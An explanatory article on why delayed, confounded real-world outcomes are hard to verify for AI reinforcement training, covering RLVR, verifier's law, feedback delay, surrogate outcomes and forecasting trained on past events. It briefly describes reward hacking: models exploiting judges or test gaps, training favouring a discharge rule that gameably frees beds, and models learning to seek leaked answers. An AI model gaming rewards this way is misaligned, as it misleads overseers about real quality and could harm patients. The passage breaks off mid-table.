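# Why the consequences of real-world actions resist cheap verification

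## What is cheap verification, and why does AI training depend on it?

In machine learning, verification means finding out whether an attempt at a task succeeded. It is cheap when a program can do it in seconds, without a person, as often as a developer likes. For example, proof-checking software accepts or rejects a formal proof line by line. A test suite runs code and compares the result with the correct one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now train them on millions of such checks. In a review of 2025 that Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" in building a model.

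Few real-world actions come with a check like that. When a city moves a bus line or a bank tightens its lending, the effects on people appear months later and are mixed with the effects of many other causes. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, and the worst outcomes are too rare to turn up in ordinary experience. How far these difficulties block the training of AI systems depends on how the training uses a check.

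### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, and training shifts it towards actions that score higher. For language models, the score at first came indirectly from people. Raters compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that second model with a program and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The language model receives a fixed reward if the program finds its answer correct and nothing if not. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that the two methods differ in what judges the answer, which is a learned model in preference tuning and a program, such as a unit test, in RLVR.

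A round of RLVR runs as follows.

1. The trainer picks a task, for instance a competition problem whose answer is on file.
2. The model makes several attempts at it, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One attempt, from start to score, is an episode.
3. A verifier, the program that takes an attempt and returns a score, marks each one.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely. What changes is the policy, the model's way of choosing actions.

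A widely used recipe for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its central quantity is the advantage of an attempt, which measures how far the attempt's score lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of eight attempts at one problem pass, the average score is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.

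| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score minus average | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Advantage | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The update pushes the model towards attempts 1, 4 and 7 and away from the other five. The calculation scores each attempt only relative to its group. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, because its score would have been further from the group's average. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the round.

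The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out: computing the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight turns +1.29 into +1.21. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree, while not dividing weakens the signal from hard questions that only a few attempts solve. All of these variants still need several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, with scores that differ because the attempts differ in quality.

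A training run can involve millions of scored attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Simple rules scored each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running its code against test cases. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

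DeepSeek deliberately kept learned judges out of this run because its researchers had seen models exploit such judges during long training. The field calls this failure reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, though not immune. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that attempts can pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting gaps in a test suite. Verifiers can also be noisy, passing some bad work and failing some good work. Even a reliable check may cover little of what people care about, since verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out such things as helpfulness and safety (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

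### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the experience of such training runs into a general claim. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to verify. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

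1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, meets all five criteria. A program can measure any proposed packing immediately, and the smaller of two valid packings is better. His example at the opposite extreme is a novel diet. Proposing "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds, but establishing whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. This reverses the asymmetry that makes sudoku good training material, where a solution is much easier to check than to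 find.

Karpathy gave a similar list in November 2025, which Willison also quoted. For a model to practise a task, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. Wei's conditions do not include resetting, probably because starting a puzzle or a proof over takes no work. Outside the computer, resetting is often the hardest condition to arrange.

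Verifier's law is a researcher's generalisation, not a theorem. Wei gives no units for either side of the proportion. The prediction is also hard to falsify, because anyone can explain an unsolved task by calling it unsolvable. His main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, nearly all of which were easy to verify. But Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains many verifiable tasks that AI has solved and very few unverifiable tasks on which anyone measured progress. It supports the claim that easy verification is enough for fast progress on solvable tasks much better than the claim that progress must be slow without it. The mechanism behind the law is better supported. Wei explains that a network learns most when it can take many update steps and each carries a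 lot of signal. The training loop shows why, since every update uses a batch of scores.

Wei also observes that work done in advance can make a task easier to verify. With an answer key, checking the answer to a hard mathematics problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a good set of test cases makes code similarly easy to check. Much of the skill in building training tasks lies in this preparation.

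### What a check costs

Even a check that looks only at the work itself can take a lot of effort. *VeriHarness* (2026) deals with long professional deliverables such as reports, workbooks and software patches. Because a long document can be right in some places and wrong in others, the system takes ten attempts at each task and judges their claims one by one against evidence. This investigation takes many steps, and turning its findings into a single score that could serve as a training reward remains future work.

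*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, considers a system with a fixed budget B that spends g to generate each candidate and v to verify it. The system can process at most B/(g + v) candidates. If verifying costs a hundred times as much as generating, halving the cost of generation raises that number by only about half a percent. A faster or cheaper model then barely helps, because verification limits how many candidates the system can process.

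For people who check the work of AI systems, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a formula in which time enters directly. The cost for a human to verify task i is

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here S_nm is the verifier's stock of experience, and w is the value of an hour of work by someone with that much experience. The remaining term, t_fb, is the feedback latency, or the time until the true outcome is known. Catalini and colleagues give a range from milliseconds, for an error that a compiler catches, to years, for a venture capital investment. The latency multiplies the other terms, so for the same expert, an outcome that takes 30 days to appear costs 8,640 times as much to verify as one that takes five minutes.

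Catalini and colleagues include all 30 days in the cost, even though nobody spends all that time checking, because somebody is liable for an error as long as it can remain undetected. Their formula divides by experience on the assumption that a seasoned expert can anticipate a slow outcome without waiting for it. But experienced experts also charge more, and if their fees rise faster than the time they save, the better verifier is also the more expensive one.

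The formula is an assumption in an economic model, not an estimate from data, so it does not show that cost rises in strict proportion to delay or that experience shortens the wait as the denominator implies. It also covers only the cost of human verification. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary execution. The delay itself still applies to the training loop, because a verifier cannot score an outcome that has not happened yet.

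### Outputs and consequences

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as verifiable domains. In all of them, the check examines an output, which is what the system itself produces or does, such as a proof, a patch, an answer or a move. A consequence is what later differs in the world because of that output. In chess the two are nearly the same, because the rules determine what a move leads to. But passing tests today doesn't establish whether a software patch will spare the company an outage next spring. Checking the final state of a computer system, such as whether a booking is now in the database, goes somewhat further than examining the output, but it doesn't cover effects outside the computer.

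A running example with invented numbers will help distinguish an output from its consequences. An AI system rewrites a hospital's rule for deciding when patients go home. The output is the new rule, a program that reads a patient's record and returns a yes or a no. In minutes, a verifier can run it on last year's records, confirm that it returns an answer for every patient, and count the beds it would have freed. The consequence is who lives and who dies because the hospital uses the new rule instead of the old one. Under the old rule, 3.0% of patients die within 30 days of going home. The new rule might lower that figure by reducing infections caught in hospital, or raise it by sending patients home before they are well.

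In the training loop, the system proposes eight versions of the rule, and the verifier passes each version that runs and frees beds. Three pass. Each gets an advantage of +1.29, exactly as in the mathematics problem, whether it would lower the 3.0% or raise it. Every part of the loop works as designed. But the surest way to free beds is to discharge people early, so the training will favour versions that do so, including those that discharge people too early.

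The obvious remedy is to have the verifier score deaths instead of beds. The preparation Wei describes would then require an answer key listing the deaths under each of the eight versions. The hospital faces four obstacles to producing that key, and each breaks at least one of Wei's conditions.

- Feedback delay: the deaths that would score a version occur up to 30 days after a patient leaves, so verification is not fast.
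- The missing counterfactual: a patient goes home under one rule and nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under another, so there is no agreed truth about which rule was better for that patient, and no way to scale the check by running all eight versions on the same people.
- Tail events: a flaw that strikes once in many years and then kills many patients at once will probably not show in the period that supplies the score, so a version with the flaw ties with a version without it and the reward cannot rank them.
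- Entanglement: a bad flu season or a shortage of nurses moves the death rate along with the rule, so the measured score is a noisy guide to the rule's quality.

Catalini and colleagues include only the delay in their formula, assuming that the truth will be known once the wait is over. But a hospital could wait the full 30 days, count every death, and still not know which of those patients would have lived under the old rule.

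## What does it cost to wait for an outcome?

Even if counting deaths after 30 days settled which version of the hospital's discharge rule was better, training on that score would still require computation for each attempt and calendar time before the score was available. In a mathematics problem the two increase together, because a longer attempt takes more of both. The hospital rule requires little computation but a long wait, because the model writes a new rule in a minute or so and then the computers sit idle for a month.

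### Computation per score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it learns something from every token. In verifiable-reward training, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single pass or fail. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares the two in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Specifying one token out of a whole vocabulary takes about 16 bits, and late in pre-training, when the model can already predict much of the text, a token still provides about 3. A pass or fail provides at most 1. Since attempts at hard reasoning problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens, the model learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software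 tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

Most scores carry less than a full bit. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the average information in one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass-or-fail result is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.95 when three in eight pass, and only 0.08 when one in a hundred does. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that in pre-training, where the model is shown the right answer, it learns more the less it expected that answer. A model that is only told "wrong" for the hundredth time learns almost nothing.

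One objection is that this kind of training works very well. DeepSeek's run of 5.3 million attempts can have delivered at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, if each score was a pass or a fail. Yet the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose fivefold. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, notes that strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates. It argues that this is because the few bits are all about the task, while most of what pre-training teaches is irrelevant to it. The essay also acknowledges that the method only works on a model that is already close to being able to do the task. Ord accepts that some bits are more valuable than others, and adds that a verifier could deliver more than one bit per attempt by giving partial credit. He suspects that the shortage of information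 instead limits how widely models improve, with larger gains on the tasks developers chose than on everything else.

The estimate is an upper limit on information per unit of computation, and progress has been fast even though the limit is low. The limit matters even less for the hospital, because a discharge rule is a short program and one bit for a few hundred tokens is a lot by these standards. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's worry that a model training to manage month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. But those projects take a person a month, and a fast model might finish one in an afternoon. The hospital would still have to wait 30 days for its outcome, however fast the model is.

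### Why more computers don't shorten the wait

Each update in a training run changes the policy, and the next attempts should come from the changed policy, so the updates happen one after another. The run therefore takes at least as long as the number of updates multiplied by the wait for scores at each update.

| Wait for each score | 10 updates | 1,000 updates | 10,400 updates, as in DeepSeek's run |
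|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 30 days | 10 months | 82 years | 854 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 10,400 years |

Only outcomes already on record, or a model of the world that runs faster than the world, escape this multiplication.

Running more episodes in parallel doesn't escape it. A hospital chain with enough patients could try 800 versions of the rule at once instead of eight, but all 800 scores would arrive on day 30, and together they would support one update. The extra attempts make that update more accurate. This does help, since a run with more accurate updates needs fewer of them, but only up to a point. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the trade-off with a formula that fits measured training runs well:

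(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Training to a given level of performance takes a minimum number of updates, even with unlimited examples per update, and a minimum number of examples, even with unlimited updates. A run that makes twice the minimum number of updates needs twice the minimum number of examples. To get within 10% of the minimum number of updates, it needs eleven times the minimum number of examples. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the same diminishing returns in training a system to play a video game, where larger batches sped up training considerably, but less than in proportion to the added hardware.

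If S_min for the discharge rule were 500 updates, the hospital would need at least 41 years. Nobody knows what S_min would be, though, and large gains have been reported from ten updates, which would take ten months at 30 days each. A hospital could wait that long. A month's delay therefore rules out long training runs much more clearly than small adjustments to a model that is already nearly right.

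### What happens if training doesn't wait

The hospital could also change the rule every day instead of waiting, each time using the deaths among patients who went home 30 days earlier. A thousand updates would then take 1,030 days, a little under three years. But every update would rest on results from a rule 30 versions old.

AI developers face a milder form of this problem, called staleness. According to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, generating attempts typically takes over 70% of training time, and adding processors barely speeds up the slowest attempts. Many developers therefore keep updating the model while older attempts are still running.

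Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics four times, changing only the lag, meaning how many updates old the attempts were. With no lag, training was stable. It collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, around step 150 with 16 and around step 130 with 32, and none of the collapsed runs recovered. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a larger model collapsing at a lag of 10 despite a strong correction for stale data. In experiments that capped the age of the data, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that milder lags also did harm, because admitting older attempts slowed early learning.

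Xu and colleagues trace the collapses to the direction of the updates. Successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions when there is no lag, but with lag they line up and training overshoots. In the hospital, month-old figures would support slightly earlier discharge, so the system would move the threshold. The next day's figures would also date from before the change and support the same move. The system could make that move 30 times before the first change showed any result, and by then it might be well past the best threshold.

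Smaller steps would limit the overshoot. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the step size and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. The largest stable step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. If this held for the hospital, updating twice as often during each 30-day wait would require steps half as large. The rule would then move about as far per month as before, so the hospital would gain very little by not waiting. But the law comes mainly from models of one and three billion parameters, trained without correction for staleness, and it describes where training becomes unstable, not how fast the model learns.

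The stale policy looks like a problem that engineers can solve, at least in part. Xu and colleagues propose a method that compares each update with the previous one and shrinks the part that repeats it. With this change, training with large lags matched training with no lag. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that older reinforcement learning systems, such as those that learned Atari games, could reuse old data freely without such care.

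Changes in the world are harder to correct for than changes in the policy, because a developer has both the old and new policies on file but no comparable record of the world. The language-model experiments on staleness used mathematics problems, where an answer that was correct 32 updates ago is still correct. Deaths among patients who went home in January, however, reflect that month's infections and staffing, which may have changed by the time the deaths are used to score the rule.

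### Delay in a stable world and a hostile one

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) gives a mathematical result on how much the changing world matters. The paper studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and learns each result some time later. It measures the learner's performance by regret, which is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight minus the total reward the learner collected. If the hospital picks one of eight rules each morning, and the reward is the number of patients who survive, its regret is how many more patients would have survived if it had used the best rule from the start.

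In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a distribution that never changes, and delay adds at most a fixed amount to regret. A result for rule 3 is equally informative whichever day it comes from, so the learner can store results as they arrive and use them when it needs them. With one choice a day and a 30-day delay, the hospital would use each inferior rule at most about 30 more times than without the delay, however long it continues.

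In an adversarial problem the learner can assume nothing about how results behave, and they may shift in the most awkward way possible. For this case Joulani and colleagues build on an older method. With a 30-day delay, the method runs 31 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has received its last result before its next turn. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each learns from only one day in 31. If a learner without delay has regret of at most f(n) after n days, the guarantee for the whole group is

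31 × f(n/31)

For many such problems, f grows with the square root of n, so in an adversarial setting the delay makes the regret bound √31 ≈ 5.6 times as large.

Later work weakens the word "multiplies". Joulani and colleagues said themselves that they could prove the multiplication unavoidable only where the learner finds out how every option would have done. The hospital sees only the results of the rule it used, a setting known as a bandit problem. For adversarial bandits, Zimmert and Seldin proved a better guarantee in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019):

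regret ≤ 4√(kn) + √(8D log k)

where k is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. Delay now enters as an added term. A lower bound that *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites has the same ingredients, so no cleverer algorithm can remove the cost. And with a constant delay of 30 days D is about 30n, which means the added term keeps growing with the square root of n. In the stable world the extra cost of delay stops growing, and in the adversarial world it doesn't.

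A real hospital lies somewhere between the two, because its patients change with the seasons and over the years but don't choose their illnesses to defeat the rule. The results also concern a choice among a handful of fixed options, so they are a much better guide to picking one of eight finished rules than to training the model that writes them.

### Effective horizon length

Before RLVR existed, Ajeya Cotra tried to put a price on slow feedback for AI training in general. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, one with an impact large enough to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula was

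training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model uses per second of its own experience. The last term is the number of rounds of feedback the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters, P. K and α are constants she estimated from past training runs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each round of feedback. Because H multiplies everything else, a task with a one-year horizon needs about 32 million times as much computation as one with a one-second horizon.

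Cotra considered every value of the horizon length H from one second to several years plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates for training a model on the scale of the human brain ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, depending on H. The formula counts waiting as computation because it assumes the model is computing the whole time. She also noted that with horizons of several years, a model that learned from people in real time would take too long to train, so most of its experience would have to run at high speed.

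*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later paper by a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, concluded on admittedly weak evidence that horizon length couldn't support practical estimates. Running a company seems to have a feedback loop up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. But someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback within days, and nobody knows how to divide the task into its shorter loops or how much each one matters. Developers can also train on short tasks first and save the long ones for the end. The length of the whole task therefore tends to overstate the cost.

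Cotra herself had listed several such shortcuts. One was to reward behaviour now because people understand that it brings benefits later, as parents do when they praise children for doing homework or brushing their teeth. This only works if people are right about the later benefits.

### Scoring something earlier

A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for a later outcome. For the hospital, an obvious candidate is whether the patient is readmitted within 48 hours. With a two-day wait, a thousand updates would take five and a half years instead of 82.

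The condition for a perfect substitute is strict. Once the hospital knows whether a patient came back, knowing which rule sent that patient home must say nothing more about the chance of death:

P(death | readmission, rule) = P(death | readmission)

The early score is reliable only if the rule affects deaths solely through readmissions, because the score will miss any other effect the rule has on deaths. The link between readmission and death in the old records must also still hold for the new patients.

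One early measurement will rarely satisfy this condition, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several. Their surrogate index predicts the late outcome from all the early measurements together, and is fitted on past records that contain both. An analyst then compares the average index under two actions instead of waiting for the outcomes. More measurements cover more of the ways an action can affect the outcome. But the condition applies to the whole set, and the early records alone can't show that the set is complete.

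The hospital's index could fail in the following way, again with invented numbers. In the old records, 4% of patients return within 48 hours, and 15% of those die within 30 days. Of the 96% who don't return, 2.5% die within 30 days. The overall death rate is 0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 2.5% = 3.0%, as before. The system then proposes a rule that keeps patients who get worse quickly in the hospital and sends those who get worse slowly home early.

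| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return within 48 hours | 4% | 3% |
| Deaths among those who return | 15% | 15% |
| Deaths among those who don't | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Deaths the index predicts | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Deaths after 30 days | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The index uses the 2.5% from the old records, so it predicts a small improvement. But deaths rise by a fifth, because patients with slow infections are now at home when the infections become dangerous. A verifier that measures only readmissions would have an even cruder flaw, because it would count a patient who dies at home on the first night, and so never returns, as a success.

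Doctors have made the mistake of relying on an early measure instead of waiting for the outcome. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many irregular extra beats, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. More patients died on the drugs than on the placebo, because the drugs caused deaths in another way even though they suppressed the extra beats.

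The doctors who prescribed those drugs were at least not searching for treatments that would look good on a heart monitor. Training a rule to reduce readmissions is a search of that kind, so if any version of the rule lowers readmissions without lowering deaths, training will tend to produce it. Past records offer limited protection against this, because they describe what happened under rules that nobody had optimised for readmissions.

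So 48-hour readmissions would not be enough on their own. The hospital could combine them with other early signs, such as a temperature reading on day two or a phone call on day seven, though each later sign adds delay. It would still use 30-day deaths to check whether the early signs continue to predict them. If the hospital updated the rule every two days on readmissions alone, it would make 15 updates before it could do the first check.

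## Can events that have already happened supply the missing rewards?

If each score takes 30 days, a thousand updates to the hospital's discharge rule would take 82 years. But the hospital's archive holds records of thousands of past discharges and the deaths that followed. A developer could show a model only what the doctors knew on the day each patient went home, ask it to predict whether the patient would die, and score the prediction immediately. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models this way, using news events instead of patients.

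### How to score a forecast

One training question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce an end or a pause to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model reads only articles published up to 15 January and gives a probability. A separate program with access to later articles determines the outcome, and the verifier scores the probability against that outcome.

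If the verifier simply gave a point for a correct yes or no, it would have no way to reward a model for knowing how sure to be. Trainers therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating its honest probability. Two rules are common. With p for the forecast, and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

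Higher is better for the log score and lower is better for the Brier score, so trainers use the negative of the Brier score as the reward. A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and −1.20 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and the average log score would fall from −0.61 to −0.76. The rules differ most in their penalties for extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, so trainers usually limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

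Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful yardstick for the experiments.

### What outcome training has achieved

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated questions about politics, economics and company decisions from a news archive, and trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of them. The model made four forecasts per question, dated between July 2024 and January 2025, about events days to several weeks ahead. A second language model, which did not see the forecasts, read later reports and decided whether each event had happened. The reward was the log score. The run took 160 updates of 32 questions each. With a two-week wait for outcomes at every update, it would have lasted about six years.

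The researchers then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated after the training questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it stated and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211 and a calibration error of 0.191. On 500 questions generated like the training set, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198.

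The untrained model was a weak starting point, since its score of 0.247 is hardly better than answering 50% every time. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because its software generates such training questions, as the company describes in *from metric to prediction forecasting supply chain disruptions with foresight learning*. They published the model and the data, so others can check the result.

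An overlapping team had tried the approach a year earlier. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. The model read news headlines from before each forecast date. Seven of its forecasts per question, combined, were slightly more accurate than the forecasts of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but clearly less accurate than the probabilities implied by the bettors' market prices.

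In both experiments the trainers chose the news the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. They trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with eight attempts at each, and kept 265 for testing. Forecast horizons ranged from 7 to 90 days, and the researchers excluded questions on which the crowd was already nearly certain.

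| Test questions | Trained model | General-purpose model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | – |
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| 265 from Polymarket | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so these Brier scores are comparable only within a row. The margin over Claude Opus 4.5 in the last row is only 0.002, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as a win over every frontier model they tested. If two models' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.1, chance will move the average difference over 265 questions by about 0.006. Both models also did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The training did cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly all. The model also learned to search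 less, particularly after the filters had blocked a result. This may be an adaptation to the filters more than a research skill, because a forecaster working in the present doesn't need them.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 tasks. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searched a news archive cut off at each forecast date. Training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the errors over every possible answer, so they are higher than those in the table. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771 and 0.680. Training with only one date per event gave a score of 0.668 on the first benchmark. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Ye and colleagues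 compared the model with the crowd only on the first benchmark, where the crowd still scored better.

Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same search results to find out what the training had improved. The trained model's better searches improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016, while its better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Without any articles, the trained model still led by 0.035, so a good part of the improvement was in its default probabilities. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model can earn such rewards with little reasoning. For instance, only 27% of the questions in the training data of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* resolved to yes, so a model scores better just by learning that most proposed events don't happen.

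Default probabilities don't explain everything, though. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general-purpose models. Higher scores are better, and giving every question the same base rate scores 22.3. Several teams have now improved several models with outcome rewards, so the finding that these rewards help is much more secure than any single comparison with a named rival.

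### Keeping the answer hidden

A past event is a fair test only if the model has no access to its outcome. Temporal leakage occurs when a forecast uses information from after the date it is supposed to be made. One source is the model's memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model trained on later text may recall whether a country entered a recession by the end of 2023 instead of forecasting it. Telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably identify which period their information comes from. The usual remedy is to train only on events that happened after the model's training data ends.

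Leaks also come from the documents a model reads. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% with DuckDuckGo. One page was a database of missile launches that dated from 2017 but that its owners had kept updating. Another was an old article whose sidebar linked to current news. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model scored 0.108 (lower is better) when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. It scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages, which was no better than reading nothing.

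Stricter filters catch most leaks but not all. An audit found 137 leaks (1.37%) in a random sample of 10,000 search results that had passed the filters of *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about a quarter of its questions. Leaks make a model look better than it is in a test, but they do more damage in training, because attempts that find the leaked answer earn more reward and the model learns to look for leaks instead of learning to forecast.

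The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If it appears in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Selection also affects whether training helps. In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from news made the model worse, and the model improved only after the questions were curated.

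### Why the horizons are short

Preventing memory leaks limits how far ahead a model can be trained to forecast, because each event has to happen after the model's knowledge ends and before training starts. Ye and colleagues used a model released in July 2025 and forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, so no forecast could cover much more than half a year. Training on five-year outcomes would require a model whose knowledge ended at least five years ago. Lee and colleagues point out that older models are weaker, and that a model trained on a short window of events may learn patterns specific to an unusual period, such as an economic boom. Each new model's knowledge also includes the events used to train the previous one, so its developers need new events.

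For 30-day outcomes, a few months of recent events are enough. For slower outcomes, Lee and colleagues suggest using older events that models have memorized poorly. A hospital's private records should work well because they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The hospital could use ten years of them, including outcomes that took years to appear.

### One outcome per event

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only on average, and each event happens once. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of an event whose true chance is 70%. The table shows each forecast's advantage, which is its log score minus the group's average.

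| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average | On average, after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| 70% | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
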